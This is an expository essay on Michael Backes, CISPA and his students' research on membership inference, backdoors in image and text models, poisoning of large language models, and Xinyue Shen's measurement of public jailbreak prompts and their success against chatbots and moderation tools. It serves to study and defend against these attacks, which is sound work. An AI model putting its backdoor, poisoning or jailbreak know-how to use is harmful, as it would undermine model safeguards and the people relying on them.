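# Michael Backes's influence on machine learning security through his students and CISPA

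## Michael Backes, CISPA and the researchers he trained or hired

Michael Backes (born 1978) is a German computer scientist who founded the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, a public research centre in Saarbrücken, and directed it until September 2026. He became known for his work in cryptography and privacy. Since about 2016, many of his papers have dealt with machine learning security, and he wrote them largely with younger researchers he had supervised, hosted or hired.

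Three kinds of attack recur in that work. *Membership inference* means working out from a model's behaviour whether a particular record was in its training data. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give a medical example in the CISPA paper *Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning in the Wild*: anyone who learns that a patient's records helped to train a model about a disease can conclude that the patient has it. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. In her doctoral thesis under Backes, *Why is Machine Learning Security so hard?* (2020), Kathrin Grosse describes a classifier for cats and dogs that labels any dog a cat if the picture contains a sunflower. A *jailbreak prompt* is text written to make a language model give answers that its safeguards should block.

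### From security protocols to a national research centre

Backes took two diplomas and a doctorate at Saarland University between 1998 and 2002, according to *Michael Backes*, his biography on the Academia Europaea website. His thesis was about security protocols, the fixed exchanges of messages that computers use to identify each other or agree on a secret key, and how to prove them secure in ways that hold for real cryptography. He then worked at IBM Research until 2005, when he became a professor at Saarland University. Two of the IBM awards that CISPA lists for him reflect his field at the time. He received one in 2004 for work on privacy architectures for companies and the other in 2005 for linking cryptography with formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system does what its designers specified.

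CISPA began in 2011 as the Center for IT-Security, Privacy and Accountability at Saarland University. It relied on project funding from the federal government, according to the Helmholtz Association, the umbrella body of Germany's large state-funded research centres. Saarland Informatics Campus' *Das neue Helmholtz-Zentrum lockt IT-Experten ins Saarland* (2017) reports that it had 140 staff by October 2017. On 13 December 2017, the association's managing director, a representative of the federal research ministry, the premier of Saarland and Backes signed the founding documents of a separate company, according to *We · are · founded!*, which Ruffing (2017) wrote for CISPA. The existing Helmholtz centres voted to admit it in September 2018, and it joined on 1 January 2019.

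The federal government pays 90% of the centre's core budget and Saarland pays 10%. This funding does not end when a project does, and in the Helmholtz Association's *Helmholtz adds 19th member Center*, Backes named long-term financing as one of the attractions of membership. Membership also made CISPA an employer of professors in its own right. According to Academia Europaea, Backes had brought 40 faculty there by May 2025. In spring 2026, with Backes still in charge, CISPA laid the foundation stone of a new campus in nearby St. Ingbert.

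### The route into machine learning

Backes came to machine learning through privacy research that did not at first target machine learning models. In 2016 he published a study of membership privacy in medical research with his doctoral student Pascal Berrang and with Mathias Humbert and Praveen Manoharan. The study built on a 2008 attack by Homer and colleagues, who showed that comparing a person's genome with the summary statistics of a genetic study can reveal whether that person took part. The Saarbrücken group tried the same with microRNAs, short molecules whose levels in the blood change with illness. Success was far from certain because a genome has tens of millions of variable positions, while biologists had identified only about five thousand microRNAs, and measurements of them are noisy.

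Berrang's 2017 thesis, *Quantifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks in Biomedical Data*, which grew out of this work, describes the attack. The attacker has the victim's microRNA profile, the study's published averages, and an estimate of the population averages. A laboratory can produce the profile from a blood sample for a few hundred dollars. The simpler of two tests computes |x − p| − |x − s| for each microRNA, where x is the victim's level, p the population average and s the study average. A positive result means that the victim's level is closer to the study average. If the results across all microRNAs are high enough, the attacker concludes that the victim took part in the study.

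The other test computes how much more probable the victim's profile would be in the study group than in the population. If its assumptions about the data hold, no other test can find more of the real participants at the same false-positive rate (the share of outsiders it wrongly flags as participants). Berrang derives that the test's strength grows with √(2m)/n, where m is the number of microRNAs with published averages and n is the number of participants. Doubling the number of participants therefore protects them about as well as withholding the averages for three quarters of the microRNAs.

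The group ran both tests on the profiles of 1,049 people, 94 healthy and the rest with one of 19 diseases. When the "study" consisted of 35 people drawn at random, the likelihood test identified more than 40% of them at a false-positive rate of 10%. With 124 people, it identified about 25%. Patients were much easier to identify when everyone in the group had the same disease. The attack identified about 60% of 124 patients with Wilms tumour, a childhood kidney cancer, at the same false-positive rate. It identified all 13 patients with stomach tumours while wrongly flagging 3.5% of the others.

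I would not read the disease figures as pure membership leakage.

Each disease group contained everyone in the dataset who had that disease, so a test that only recognised the disease would also have scored well. Berrang attributes the difference to the strong effect of illness on microRNA levels. The random groups avoid this problem and show a real but smaller leak.

To defend against the attack, the group added random noise to the published averages using differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can change what a study releases. The noise could make the attack little better than guessing, but at strict settings it obscured most of the averages. Withholding some of the microRNAs did not stop the attack. Berrang advised researchers to publish averages only for groups of at least a couple of hundred people.

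The paper lists its authors alphabetically, so Backes comes first. Berrang credits Humbert with the general idea, Humbert and himself with the design of the attack, and Manoharan with most of the comparison of privacy mechanisms. The only contribution he lists for Backes is reviewing the paper, which he says every author did.

Backes's part is clearer in the work on *adversarial examples*, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Grosse writes that Backes and two Penn State University researchers, Patrick McDaniel and Nicolas Papernot, decided to try such attacks on malware detectors together, and that she and Manoharan then met Papernot to carry out the project. The same five people later looked for a defence.

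Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues argued in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) that a classifier works well on data like its training data, so inputs that fool it must differ statistically from that data. They used a statistical test that estimates whether two sets of inputs come from the same source. Fifty adversarial inputs were often enough for a confident result. The test works on batches and cannot identify individual adversarial inputs, so the group also added an "adversarial" category to the classifier and trained it to put manipulated inputs there. They tried this on handwritten digits, Android malware and microRNA profiles. The classifier caught more than 80% of the adversarial inputs on two of these datasets. It caught few on the third, but attackers had to alter their inputs 150% more to succeed.

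The defence did not last. In May 2017, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* reported ways around ten detection methods, and its references include the detector from Saarbrücken and Penn State. Grosse and colleagues added a footnote conceding that optimisation-based attacks, which require more computation, defeat their approach. By 2020, Grosse had concluded that nobody had a satisfactory defence against any of the attacks studied in the field.

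### Yang Zhang's arrival

Yang Zhang, Backes's most prolific co-author on machine learning, was a postdoc with him, not his doctoral student. Zhang's *CV* (2020) lists Sjouke Mauw and Jun Pang of the University of Luxembourg as his doctoral supervisors and Backes as his postdoctoral host at CISPA in 2017 and 2018.

Zhang had already published with Pang on predicting friendship from distance in 2015, so this line of research began in Luxembourg. In *walk2friends*, Backes, Pang and colleagues (2017) used location check-ins on Instagram to infer which users were friends. They linked each user to the places they had visited and generated random walks through this network, with frequent visits making a step more likely. They then used the walks to train a small neural network that turns each user into a list of numbers. Users with similar surroundings in the network get similar lists, and pairs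 with similar lists are probably friends. The attacker doesn't need to know any friendships beforehand, and the method works even on pairs who have never visited the same place, who made up more than half of all pairs. Given one pair of friends and one pair of strangers, it ranks the friends higher about 80% of the time. Backes's contribution to this research included the post that brought Zhang to Saarbrücken.

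In *walk2friends*, the attacker used machine learning as a tool. Membership inference attacks on trained models made machine learning the target. Zou and colleagues credit the first such attack to Shokri and colleagues, and Ahmed Salem, a doctoral student at CISPA, built on it. Salem also worked on backdoor attacks, in which the attacker interferes with the training itself. Zhang had also joined the biomedical research, and Berrang credits him with large parts of the programming and evaluation for the last paper in the thesis. *Membership Inference Against DNA Methylation Databases* (2020), by Hagestedt, Humbert and colleagues including Backes and Zhang, continued that research.

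CISPA made Zhang a research group leader in January 2019 and a tenure-track faculty member in February 2020. He has had tenure since May 2023.

### Who supervised whom

Berrang and Grosse both name Backes as their supervisor, and neither thesis indicates a second one. In Grosse's account, he mostly arranged collaborations. Besides the agreement with McDaniel and Papernot, he made the contact with the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence that led to her work on Gaussian processes, a family of models whose predictions include a measure of uncertainty.

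Humbert was Backes's colleague and co-author. He worked closely with Berrang for most of Berrang's doctorate. He had moved to the Swiss Data Science Center by the time *walk2friends* appeared, and by 2020 he was at the Cyber-Defence Campus of armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency.

Salem (2022), in *Adversarial Inference and Manipulation of Machine Learning Models*, thanks Backes as his advisor and Zhang for guiding him throughout his doctorate. He says the idea for his first membership-inference paper came from a discussion between Humbert and Zhang, and lists Backes among those who gave feedback on the design. Zhang (2026), in *CV*, counts Salem as his doctoral student from February 2017, one month after Zhang arrived as a postdoc. Both accounts can be true, since Backes held the formal role and Zhang did much of the day-to-day supervision.

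Xinyue Shen's main supervisor was Zhang, not Backes. Zhang lists her among his doctoral students from October 2022, and she was a teaching assistant for his CISPA course *Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. Backes co-authored her study of jailbreak prompts in public use. He may also have had a formal role in her doctorate, since such arrangements were common in the group. For example, Ziqing Yang, another of Zhang's students, names Backes and Zhang as joint advisors. In 2026 CISPA still listed Shen as a doctoral student.

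### Where Zhang's former students went

By January 2026 seven doctoral students and postdocs had left Zhang's group, not counting visitors. The table gives their posts as Zhang lists them.

| Name | Role in the group | Post in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmed Salem | Doctoral student, 2017–2022 | Senior researcher, Microsoft Security Response Center |
| Bartlomiej Surma | Doctoral student, 2016–2021 | Software engineer, Google |
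| Xinlei He | Doctoral student, 2020–2023 | Full professor, Wuhan University |
| Zheng Li | Doctoral student, 2021–2023 | Full professor, Shandong University |
| Zhengyu Zhao | Postdoc, 2022–2023 | Full professor, Xi'an Jiaotong University |
| Zeyang Sha | Doctoral student, 2023–2024 | Senior algorithmic engineer, Ant Financial |
| Rui Wen | Doctoral student, 2021–2025 | Assistant professor, Institute of Science Tokyo |

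He had first gone to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in Guangzhou as an assistant professor. Li returned to the region where Zhang had taken his bachelor's and master's degrees, at Shandong University. Frequent co-authorship is a poor guide to who belonged to whose group. Min Chen was first author on three papers with Backes and Zhang, on facial recognition and on making models forget data, but is not on Zhang's list of current or former members.

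The largest claim about Backes as a mentor comes from his Academia Europaea biography, which credits him with 27 former group members who went on to faculty positions around the world and calls his record in this respect "second to none". The biography is a tribute and names none of the 27. Here too, students whom Backes and Zhang shared could count for either man. The division is unclear in Surma's case, because Zhang lists him from October 2016, three months before Zhang himself came to CISPA.

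## Ahmed Salem's work on membership inference and backdoors

### Attacks with fewer assumptions

Salem built on an attack from Cornell. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) considered an attacker with only black-box access to a classifier, meaning the attacker can send it records and read its outputs but cannot look inside. For each record, the classifier returns confidence scores, the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. These scores often differ for records from the training data, mainly because of overfitting, where the model has fitted its training records so closely that it does much better on them than on new ones.

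An attacker needs examples of this difference to exploit it but does not know which records are in the target's training data. Shokri and colleagues therefore trained shadow models to imitate the target. The attacker chooses the training data for these models and so knows which records are members. The attacker then trains another classifier, the attack model, on the shadow models' scores to distinguish members from non-members, and applies it to the target's scores. Median accuracy was 94% against models that Google's cloud service had trained on 10,000 shopping records and 74% against those trained by Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing.

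This took between 10 and 100 shadow models, depending on the dataset. The attacker also had to know the target's structure or have access to the service that trained it, and needed data from the same distribution as the target's. Shokri and colleagues had already relaxed the data requirement. They made artificial records by altering random ones until the target classified them confidently, and still reached 90% against Google's models. But each artificial record took 156 queries, and they acknowledged that the method might fail on high-resolution images.

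Salem, Zhang and colleagues relaxed all of these assumptions in *ML-Leaks*, which appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2019 with Backes as the last of six authors. They used eight datasets: census records (Adult), newsgroup posts (News), Foursquare check-ins (Location), shopping histories (Purchase), face photographs (Face), handwritten digits (MNIST), and two sets of small colour images, with 10 and 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100).

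Salem and his coauthors first trained a single shadow model and gave the attack model only the three highest confidence scores. On Purchase with 100 classes, 89% of the records the attack flagged were members (its precision), and it found 86% of all members (its recall). On CIFAR-100, both figures were 95%. Using ten shadow models instead of one made no significant difference.

The attack did not work on every model, and its precision and recall on Adult were only around 0.5. The Adult model was 2 percentage points more accurate on its training data than on new data, while the gap for CIFAR-100 was 78 points.

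Knowing the target's structure mattered little as long as the attacker used the same type of model as the target. A shadow network whose size and training settings were half the target's did almost as well. A different type of model did not work well, so Salem and colleagues trained a neural network, a logistic regression and a random forest on the same data and pooled their outputs. Against neural networks and logistic regressions, the pooled attack matched an attack that used knowledge of the target's structure. Against random forests, precision fell from 1.0 to 0.94.

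More surprisingly, Salem and colleagues found that they could train the shadow model on an unrelated dataset. They reasoned that it only had to show how confidence scores generally differ between members and non-members. A shadow model trained on faces attacked CIFAR-100 with precision and recall of 0.95, as good as one trained on similar images. Against News, shopping data worked better than newsgroup posts. However, some pairs of datasets failed, and the paper's overall comparison uses the best-performing pair for each target, which a real attacker would not know in advance.

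Their simplest attack needs no shadow model. It flags a record as training data if the target's highest confidence score is above a threshold. No fixed threshold worked on every dataset, so the attacker sends the target random made-up records, which are almost certainly not in the training data, and sets the threshold so that only 10% of them reach it. This attack was only slightly worse than the others, mostly in precision. Yeom and colleagues had proposed something similar, but their attacker has to know the record's correct label.

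### Two defences and their cost

Both defences in *ML-Leaks* reduce overfitting. Dropout removes a random share of a neural network's connections in each round of training. With half of them removed, the attack's precision on the Purchase dataset with 100 classes fell from 0.89 to 0.64, and its recall fell from 0.86 to 0.63. Dropout also made the target model more accurate on over half of the datasets, but it did little to protect the News dataset.

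Model stacking works with any type of classifier. The defender trains two models on separate data, then trains a third on different data to combine their outputs, so each record directly influences only one model. Stacking protected the News dataset, which dropout had not, but it reduced accuracy more than dropout did on several datasets, including the shopping data.

Later tests suggest that this drawback can be severe. In *MemGuard* (2019), Jia, Salem and colleagues found that stacking made the attack no better than guessing but changed the target's answer for 18% of tissue images, 38% of hospital records and 56% of location records. They had only 1,000 training records for the images and locations, and stacking divides these among three models, so fewer answers would probably change with more data.

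MemGuard, a joint project of the CISPA group and two researchers at Duke University, alters the target model's confidence scores without changing the model. The attacker uses a classifier to recognise members, and adversarial examples can fool classifiers. The defender therefore trains its own membership classifier and looks for small changes to the scores that make it no better than random guessing. The same changes usually mislead the attacker's classifier too. They never change which answer has the highest score, so users still get the same prediction.

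On the location data, the attacks had been right 65% to 81% of the time. MemGuard reduced all of them to random guessing, but it distorted the scores by an average of about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 2, a considerable change for anyone who relies on them. In *Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory*, a later paper with Backes and Zhang, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that MemGuard fails when the attacker ignores the scores and uses only the predicted label.

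### The dispute over accuracy

The figures in *ML-Leaks* are averages over all records. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argued that averages are the wrong measure for privacy. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members to sort. Attack A flags 600 members and 400 non-members, so it is 60% accurate and 60% of its flags are right. Attack B flags only 10 members and 1 non-member. Its accuracy is about 50%, barely better than guessing, but 91% of its flags are right. Attack A is more accurate overall, but any one of its flags is weak evidence of membership, while Attack B identifies ten members with high confidence.

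Real attacks had the same problem. One attack guesses that a record was in the training set if the model's error, or loss, on it is low. It was 60% accurate on CIFAR-10, but among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. Carlini and colleagues proposed judging attacks by the share of members they find at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. By this measure, the attack by Shokri and colleagues found 0.3% of members on CIFAR-10 and 1.6% on CIFAR-100, even with 256 shadow models.

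The number of shadow models was therefore not the main problem. Carlini and colleagues used just as many in their attack, LiRA, but trained half of them with the record in question and half without it. The attacker can then see how membership changes the confidence score of that record, which matters because some records are easy to classify whether or not the model has trained on them. The attacker then compares how probable the target model's score is in each case, much as in the microRNA study's likelihood test. LiRA found 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100.

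Carlini and colleagues did not re-score the attacks in *ML-Leaks*, but the objection applies to it. With equal numbers of members and non-members, precision and recall of 0.95 imply a false-positive rate of 5%. If only one candidate in a hundred were a member, about five out of six candidates flagged as members would be non-members.

Backes and Zhang's group then re-evaluated *ML-Leaks* in the paper by Liu and colleagues, which Salem did not co-author. The paper also introduced a new attack that uses how a record's loss changes during training. A non-member can have a low loss simply because it is an easy example, but its loss tends to be low from early in training, while a member's loss often falls more gradually as the model learns the record. The attack can therefore distinguish members from non-members even when their final losses are the same.

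An attacker with black-box access cannot watch the target's training, so Liu and colleagues approximate it by training a copy on the target's outputs. They save the copy after each pass through the data and measure a record's loss on every saved version. They do the same with a shadow model, whose training records they know, and train the attack model on the resulting sequences of losses.

The table shows their results for one type of neural network. CINIC-10 is a larger dataset related to CIFAR-10, and GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs.

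| Dataset | *ML-Leaks*: accuracy | *ML-Leaks*: members found at 0.1% false positives | Loss trajectory: accuracy | Loss trajectory: members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.0% | 0.1% | 65.0% | 2.1% |
| CINIC-10 | 62.3% | 0.0% | 73.0% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.7% | 0.2% | 80.0% | 4.9% |
| GTSRB | 67.7% | 0.3% | 83.9% | 7.3% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, random flagging would also find 0.1% of members, so *ML-Leaks* performed close to chance on all four datasets. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was also far below what one would expect from the 2019 figures, probably partly because the 2022 target model was less overfitted. The gap between its training and test accuracy was 52 points, compared with 78 for the 2019 target.

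The new attack did about as well as LiRA on CINIC-10, where LiRA found 5.0% of members, without training hundreds of shadow models. But it needs a lot of data, and it found only 1.8% of members with 20,000 records for training the copies instead of 220,000. The target models were also still heavily overfitted, and when Liu and colleagues tripled the target's training data, the share of members found fell from 5.3% to 2.8%.

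### Membership inference on language models

Developers often train large language models on each text only once, which leaves little overfitting to exploit. Several attacks still seemed to work well until other researchers examined the tests. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains the flaw in a benchmark that used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. Das and colleagues had shown that a classifier that only counts words, and has no access to the language model, could find 94.7% of the members at a 5% false-positive rate by telling old articles from new ones.

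For a fairer test, Wang and colleagues took models partway through training and compared texts the models had already processed with texts that came later in the same shuffled order. They tried six attacks on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Overall, no attack did significantly better than guessing.

None of these attacks used LiRA's method of training many comparison models, which takes a lot of compute. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues used it in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), training more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters. Most of the paper's authors were at Google DeepMind or universities, but two, Franziska Boenisch and Adam Dziedzic, were at CISPA. They report the AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. Under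 normal training conditions, LiRA's AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70, and larger models were not consistently easier to attack. When they trained a small model twice on half the text, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74.

The success of these attacks also depends on the kind of text. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of language models with public training data. The best average AUC was 0.68. One of the simplest attacks was among those that reached this average. It compares the model's loss on a text with how far the text can be compressed, and it scored only 0.59 on data from the first and largest stage of training. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect than anything else.

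The most direct evidence comes from Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated an official late stage in the training of the smallest OLMo 2 model, but added one document from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, chosen by coin flip. The Allen Institute for AI had published its original run, so they could compare two models whose training data differed only in these additions.

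The attack identified only 3.8% of the documents that the model had seen once, at a false-positive rate of 1%, even with a closer comparison than any real attacker would have. Banaei and colleagues raised this to 31.4% with better scoring and a separate threshold for each kind of text, in an analysis they added after finalizing their original plan. Repetition helped more. The attack identified most documents once the model had seen them between four and eight times.

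Membership inference works better on groups of documents than on single ones. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that a collection was in the training data. Fourteen were needed with a comparison model that an attacker could realistically train from the public recipe. The method is therefore more promising for a publisher checking whether a developer used its archive than for someone worried about one document. The publisher would still need similar texts that the model had never seen, and a good comparison model, which is hard to get when a developer keeps its training recipe secret.

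### Backdoors in images and text

Salem's other main line of work at CISPA was backdoors. A simple backdoor has a fixed trigger, such as the same small pattern in the same corner of every image. In *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, a 2020 preprint, Salem and his co-authors proposed triggers that vary in both pattern and position. In two of the three versions of their attack, an algorithm generates the triggers.

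Models with such a backdoor were as accurate as clean ones on ordinary inputs, at 99% on MNIST and 70% on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. An owner who checks only accuracy would therefore miss the backdoor. A defender also cannot assume that there is a single pattern to look for.

*BadNL* (2020), which Salem also co-authored, extended backdoor attacks to text. An extra word can easily change a sentence's meaning or make it read oddly, whereas a few altered pixels may not change what a picture shows. The group therefore designed three classes of triggers to preserve meaning. They measured the similarity between the altered sentences and the originals automatically and also asked people to compare them. People judged the meaning to be better preserved with the new triggers, and the models continued to work normally on clean text. Several other groups were also working on backdoors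 in language models at the time.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, that the number of malicious documents needed to plant a backdoor in a large language model stayed almost the same across models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on over forty times as much text as the smallest. The share of the training data that an attacker must control therefore shrinks as models grow. Earlier studies had assumed that this share was fixed, which would make larger models harder to attack because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task.

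### Salem's research at Microsoft

At Microsoft, Salem has worked on privacy definitions as well as attacks. He co-wrote *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (2023) with Giovanni Cherubin and others. The paper expresses membership inference and related attacks as formal games between an attacker and a challenger, which can be used to prove when protection against one attack also protects against another. He also co-wrote *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023) with Nils Lukas and others, which measured how often language models reveal names and other personal details from their training data. Differential privacy reduced this leakage but did not eliminate it.

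More recently, Salem has studied jailbreaks. In 2024 Mark Russinovich, Salem and Ronen Eldan described Crescendo, a jailbreak that starts with harmless questions and leads a chatbot towards forbidden content over several turns.

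## Xinyue Shen's study of jailbreak prompts in public use

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured the jailbreak prompts that ordinary users were already sharing online, rather than an attack devised by researchers, such as Crescendo. Earlier studies had examined fewer than 100 prompts from a single source or generated new ones automatically. Shen's group argued that the public prompts mattered more because anyone could copy and use them immediately and many automatic methods start from them.

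Xinyue Shen, Zhang's doctoral student, is the first of the paper's five authors. Backes is third, and Zhang is last and the corresponding author. The first preprint, from August 2023, covered 6,387 prompts collected over six months. The final version, which Shen and colleagues presented at the ACM CCS security conference in 2024, covers more than twice as many prompts, collected over a year.

### Collecting and grouping the prompts

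The group searched three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three websites for sharing prompts and two open datasets. They collected 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023 and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreak prompts, mostly from users' own tags. Three people also labelled a sample of 400 prompts by hand and agreed almost perfectly with each other, but the published figure doesn't measure how well their labels matched the users' tags.

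Jailbreak prompts made up 9% of the collection, but this is not an estimate of how often people try to jailbreak chatbots. Some of the sources specialised in jailbreaks, and the group took only posts tagged as jailbreaks from r/ChatGPT, the largest of the Reddit forums. All 176 prompts from that forum are therefore jailbreak prompts.

Many of the prompts were variants of one another. The group compared every pair by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and ran a standard clustering algorithm on the resulting network. This produced 131 clusters of prompts, which the paper calls communities. Over 90% had fewer than nine prompts, and these small communities typically appeared in two sources and disappeared within weeks. The larger ones spread across seven sources on average and lasted about seven months.

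Most of the people who posted jailbreak prompts were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts, 79% did so only once. But 28 accounts kept posting and refining prompts for more than 100 days, and the most active shared 36 prompts on three Discord servers. From September 2023, most new jailbreak prompts appeared on websites such as FlowGPT, not on Reddit or Discord.

### Tests on six language models

The study used 390 different questions. GPT-4 wrote 30 for each of 13 uses that OpenAI's policy prohibited, and the group checked them. The group then chose five jailbreak prompts from each of the 11 largest communities, 55 in all, and asked each of six models every question five times with every prompt. This produced 107,250 samples per model (390 × 55 × 5), which is the size the abstract gives for the question set. The group also asked the models the questions without a jailbreak prompt.

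| Model | Success rate without a jailbreak prompt | Average with the 55 prompts | Most effective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |

Five prompts had an attack success rate above 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest of them had been online for more than 240 days.

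The rates without a jailbreak prompt are high largely because the models rarely refused some kinds of questions, such as requests for legal or financial advice. GPT-3.5 answered 97% of the questions about political campaigning when asked directly, and the jailbreak prompts lowered this to 90%. Some of these prompts had been written for other purposes, and the model declined to write campaign emails when given one meant for sexual role-play because the emails did not fit its role.

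The effect was much larger where the safeguards had been working. In six categories (illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm, fraud and privacy violations), GPT-3.5 answered fewer than 14% of the questions when asked directly. Jailbreak prompts raised the average success rate across these six from 9% to 60%. I think this is a better measure of the danger in 2023 than the overall averages.

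Some less popular prompts also worked. The group tested another 129 from the smaller communities on GPT-3.5, and 16 of them succeeded more than 95% of the time.

External moderation tools, which check the questions or answers separately from the model, helped little on average. OpenAI's moderation service lowered the jailbreak prompts' success rate on GPT-3.5 by 9 percentage points, OpenChatKit's moderation model by 3 and Nvidia's NeMo-Guardrails by 2. OpenAI's service did better against the most effective prompt, cutting that prompt's success rate from 99% to 56%.

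### Public prompts and actual misuse

These tests measured what the prompts could do when combined with questions generated by GPT-4. They did not measure how people used the prompts, since forum posts don't show which questions readers went on to ask.

The collection also misses prompts that people kept private. Some Discord users asked others not to post their prompts on public platforms, and one community of prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit. The public prompts also mostly targeted one model, with 90% of the jailbreak prompts on FlowGPT aimed at GPT-3.5.

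*Don't Listen To Me* (2024) analysed existing prompts and also studied how 92 people with different kinds of expertise wrote jailbreak prompts. An experiment like this can include people who would never post on a forum, although it does not show what they would do on their own.

### Results on later models

Before the final version of the paper appeared, Shen's group repeated the test on three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023. The jailbreak prompts' average success rate was 68.5% on the March version and 67% on the June version, but fell to 10% on the November version. The November version still answered 42% of the questions when asked directly, so using a jailbreak prompt had become less effective than using none. It even refused to add one and one when the request came with a jailbreak prompt. The group concluded that OpenAI had probably added an undisclosed safeguard against the prompts themselves.

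Despite this safeguard, three prompts from the smaller communities worked more than 80% of the time, and altering the prompts from the large communities raised their highest success rate from 48% to 86%.

The group's next study compared the forum prompts with newer attacks. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (2024), Chu, Liu and colleagues, including Shen, Backes and Zhang, tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. The methods included the three prompts with the most votes on JailbreakChat, one of the websites in Shen's collection. The team reused some of the questions from *Do Anything Now* and generated others in a similar way, for a total of 160 questions in 16 categories.

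The final version, *JailbreakRadar* by Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), added DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024. The three forum prompts worked on it 52% to 100% of the time, but almost never worked on Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1, which came out earlier in 2024. A newer model was therefore not necessarily safer, and old public prompts could still work where a developer had not guarded against them.

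The most effective automated attack had an average success rate of 87%. But it builds on known prompts, and Prompt-Guard, a small filter model from Meta, reduced the success rates of both this attack and the forum prompts to 0%. Four methods that do not start from known prompts still succeeded 16% to 36% of the time with all eight tested defences running together.

All six models in *Do Anything Now* came out between November 2022 and June 2023, so its success rates describe models from that period. The 2025 comparison does not show how vulnerable the models of late 2026 are. Researchers were still jailbreaking leading models in 2026, but their results do not show whether the old forum prompts work on those models.

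### What counts as a successful jailbreak

Shen's group could not read 107,250 responses for each model, so they used ChatGLM, one of the six models they were testing, to judge whether each response answered the question. Given 15 labelled examples, ChatGLM matched the group's own labels on 90% of a sample of 400 responses. About 91% of the responses it marked as answering the question did so, and it found 92% of all those that did.

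These errors nearly cancel out. If ChatGLM was equally accurate for every model, the average for GPT-3.5 should have been about 67% instead of 68.5%. There is no separate figure for how well ChatGLM judged its own answers. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, recommends publishing a judge's precision and recall, which Shen's group did, and correcting the success rates for its precision, which the group did not.

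A more serious problem is that a yes-or-no verdict can count a vague or wrong answer as a success. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that existing automated judges rated jailbreaks as far more effective than human raters did. It also found that jailbreaks tended to make models less capable, so a model that no longer refused might still give a poor answer. This may not hold for newer models, since *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion.

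In their 2024 comparison, Chu and colleagues in the Saarbrücken group first tried a stricter judge, having GPT-4 check three things, including whether the response contained the information the attacker wanted. Its labels matched human labels for 95% of 640 responses. A year later, the group found that this judge also counted too many attacks as successful.

*JADES* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which Backes and Zhang also co-wrote, proposed marking answers more like exam papers. A language model splits the harmful question into up to five smaller ones and gives each a weight. Other steps remove irrelevant sentences from the response and match the rest to the smaller questions. A judge model then scores each part from 0 to 1. A weighted total of 0.25 or less counts as a failed jailbreak, 0.75 or more as a full success, and anything in between as a partial success.

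The group tested JADES on 400 responses that three people had labelled. With partial successes counted as successes, it agreed with the human labels 98.5% of the time. Of the responses that the judge from the earlier comparison counted as successes, 15% were failures.

They then rescored five known attacks, including the prompts from JailbreakChat. On Vicuna, the success rate of the JailbreakChat prompts fell from 90% under a widely used benchmark's judge to 63% under JADES, and only 5% of the attempts were full successes. On versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from November 2023 and January 2024, the success rate was 0% under both judges.

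Chu and colleagues concluded that earlier work had overstated the risk and that most successes were only partial. The second conclusion is less well supported than the first, because JADES downgraded 41% of the responses that people had labelled full successes. People rated 46% of the successes among the 400 labelled responses as full, while JADES usually rated 25% or less as full when it rescored the attacks. The questions differed, but JADES's strict marking probably explains at least part of the gap.

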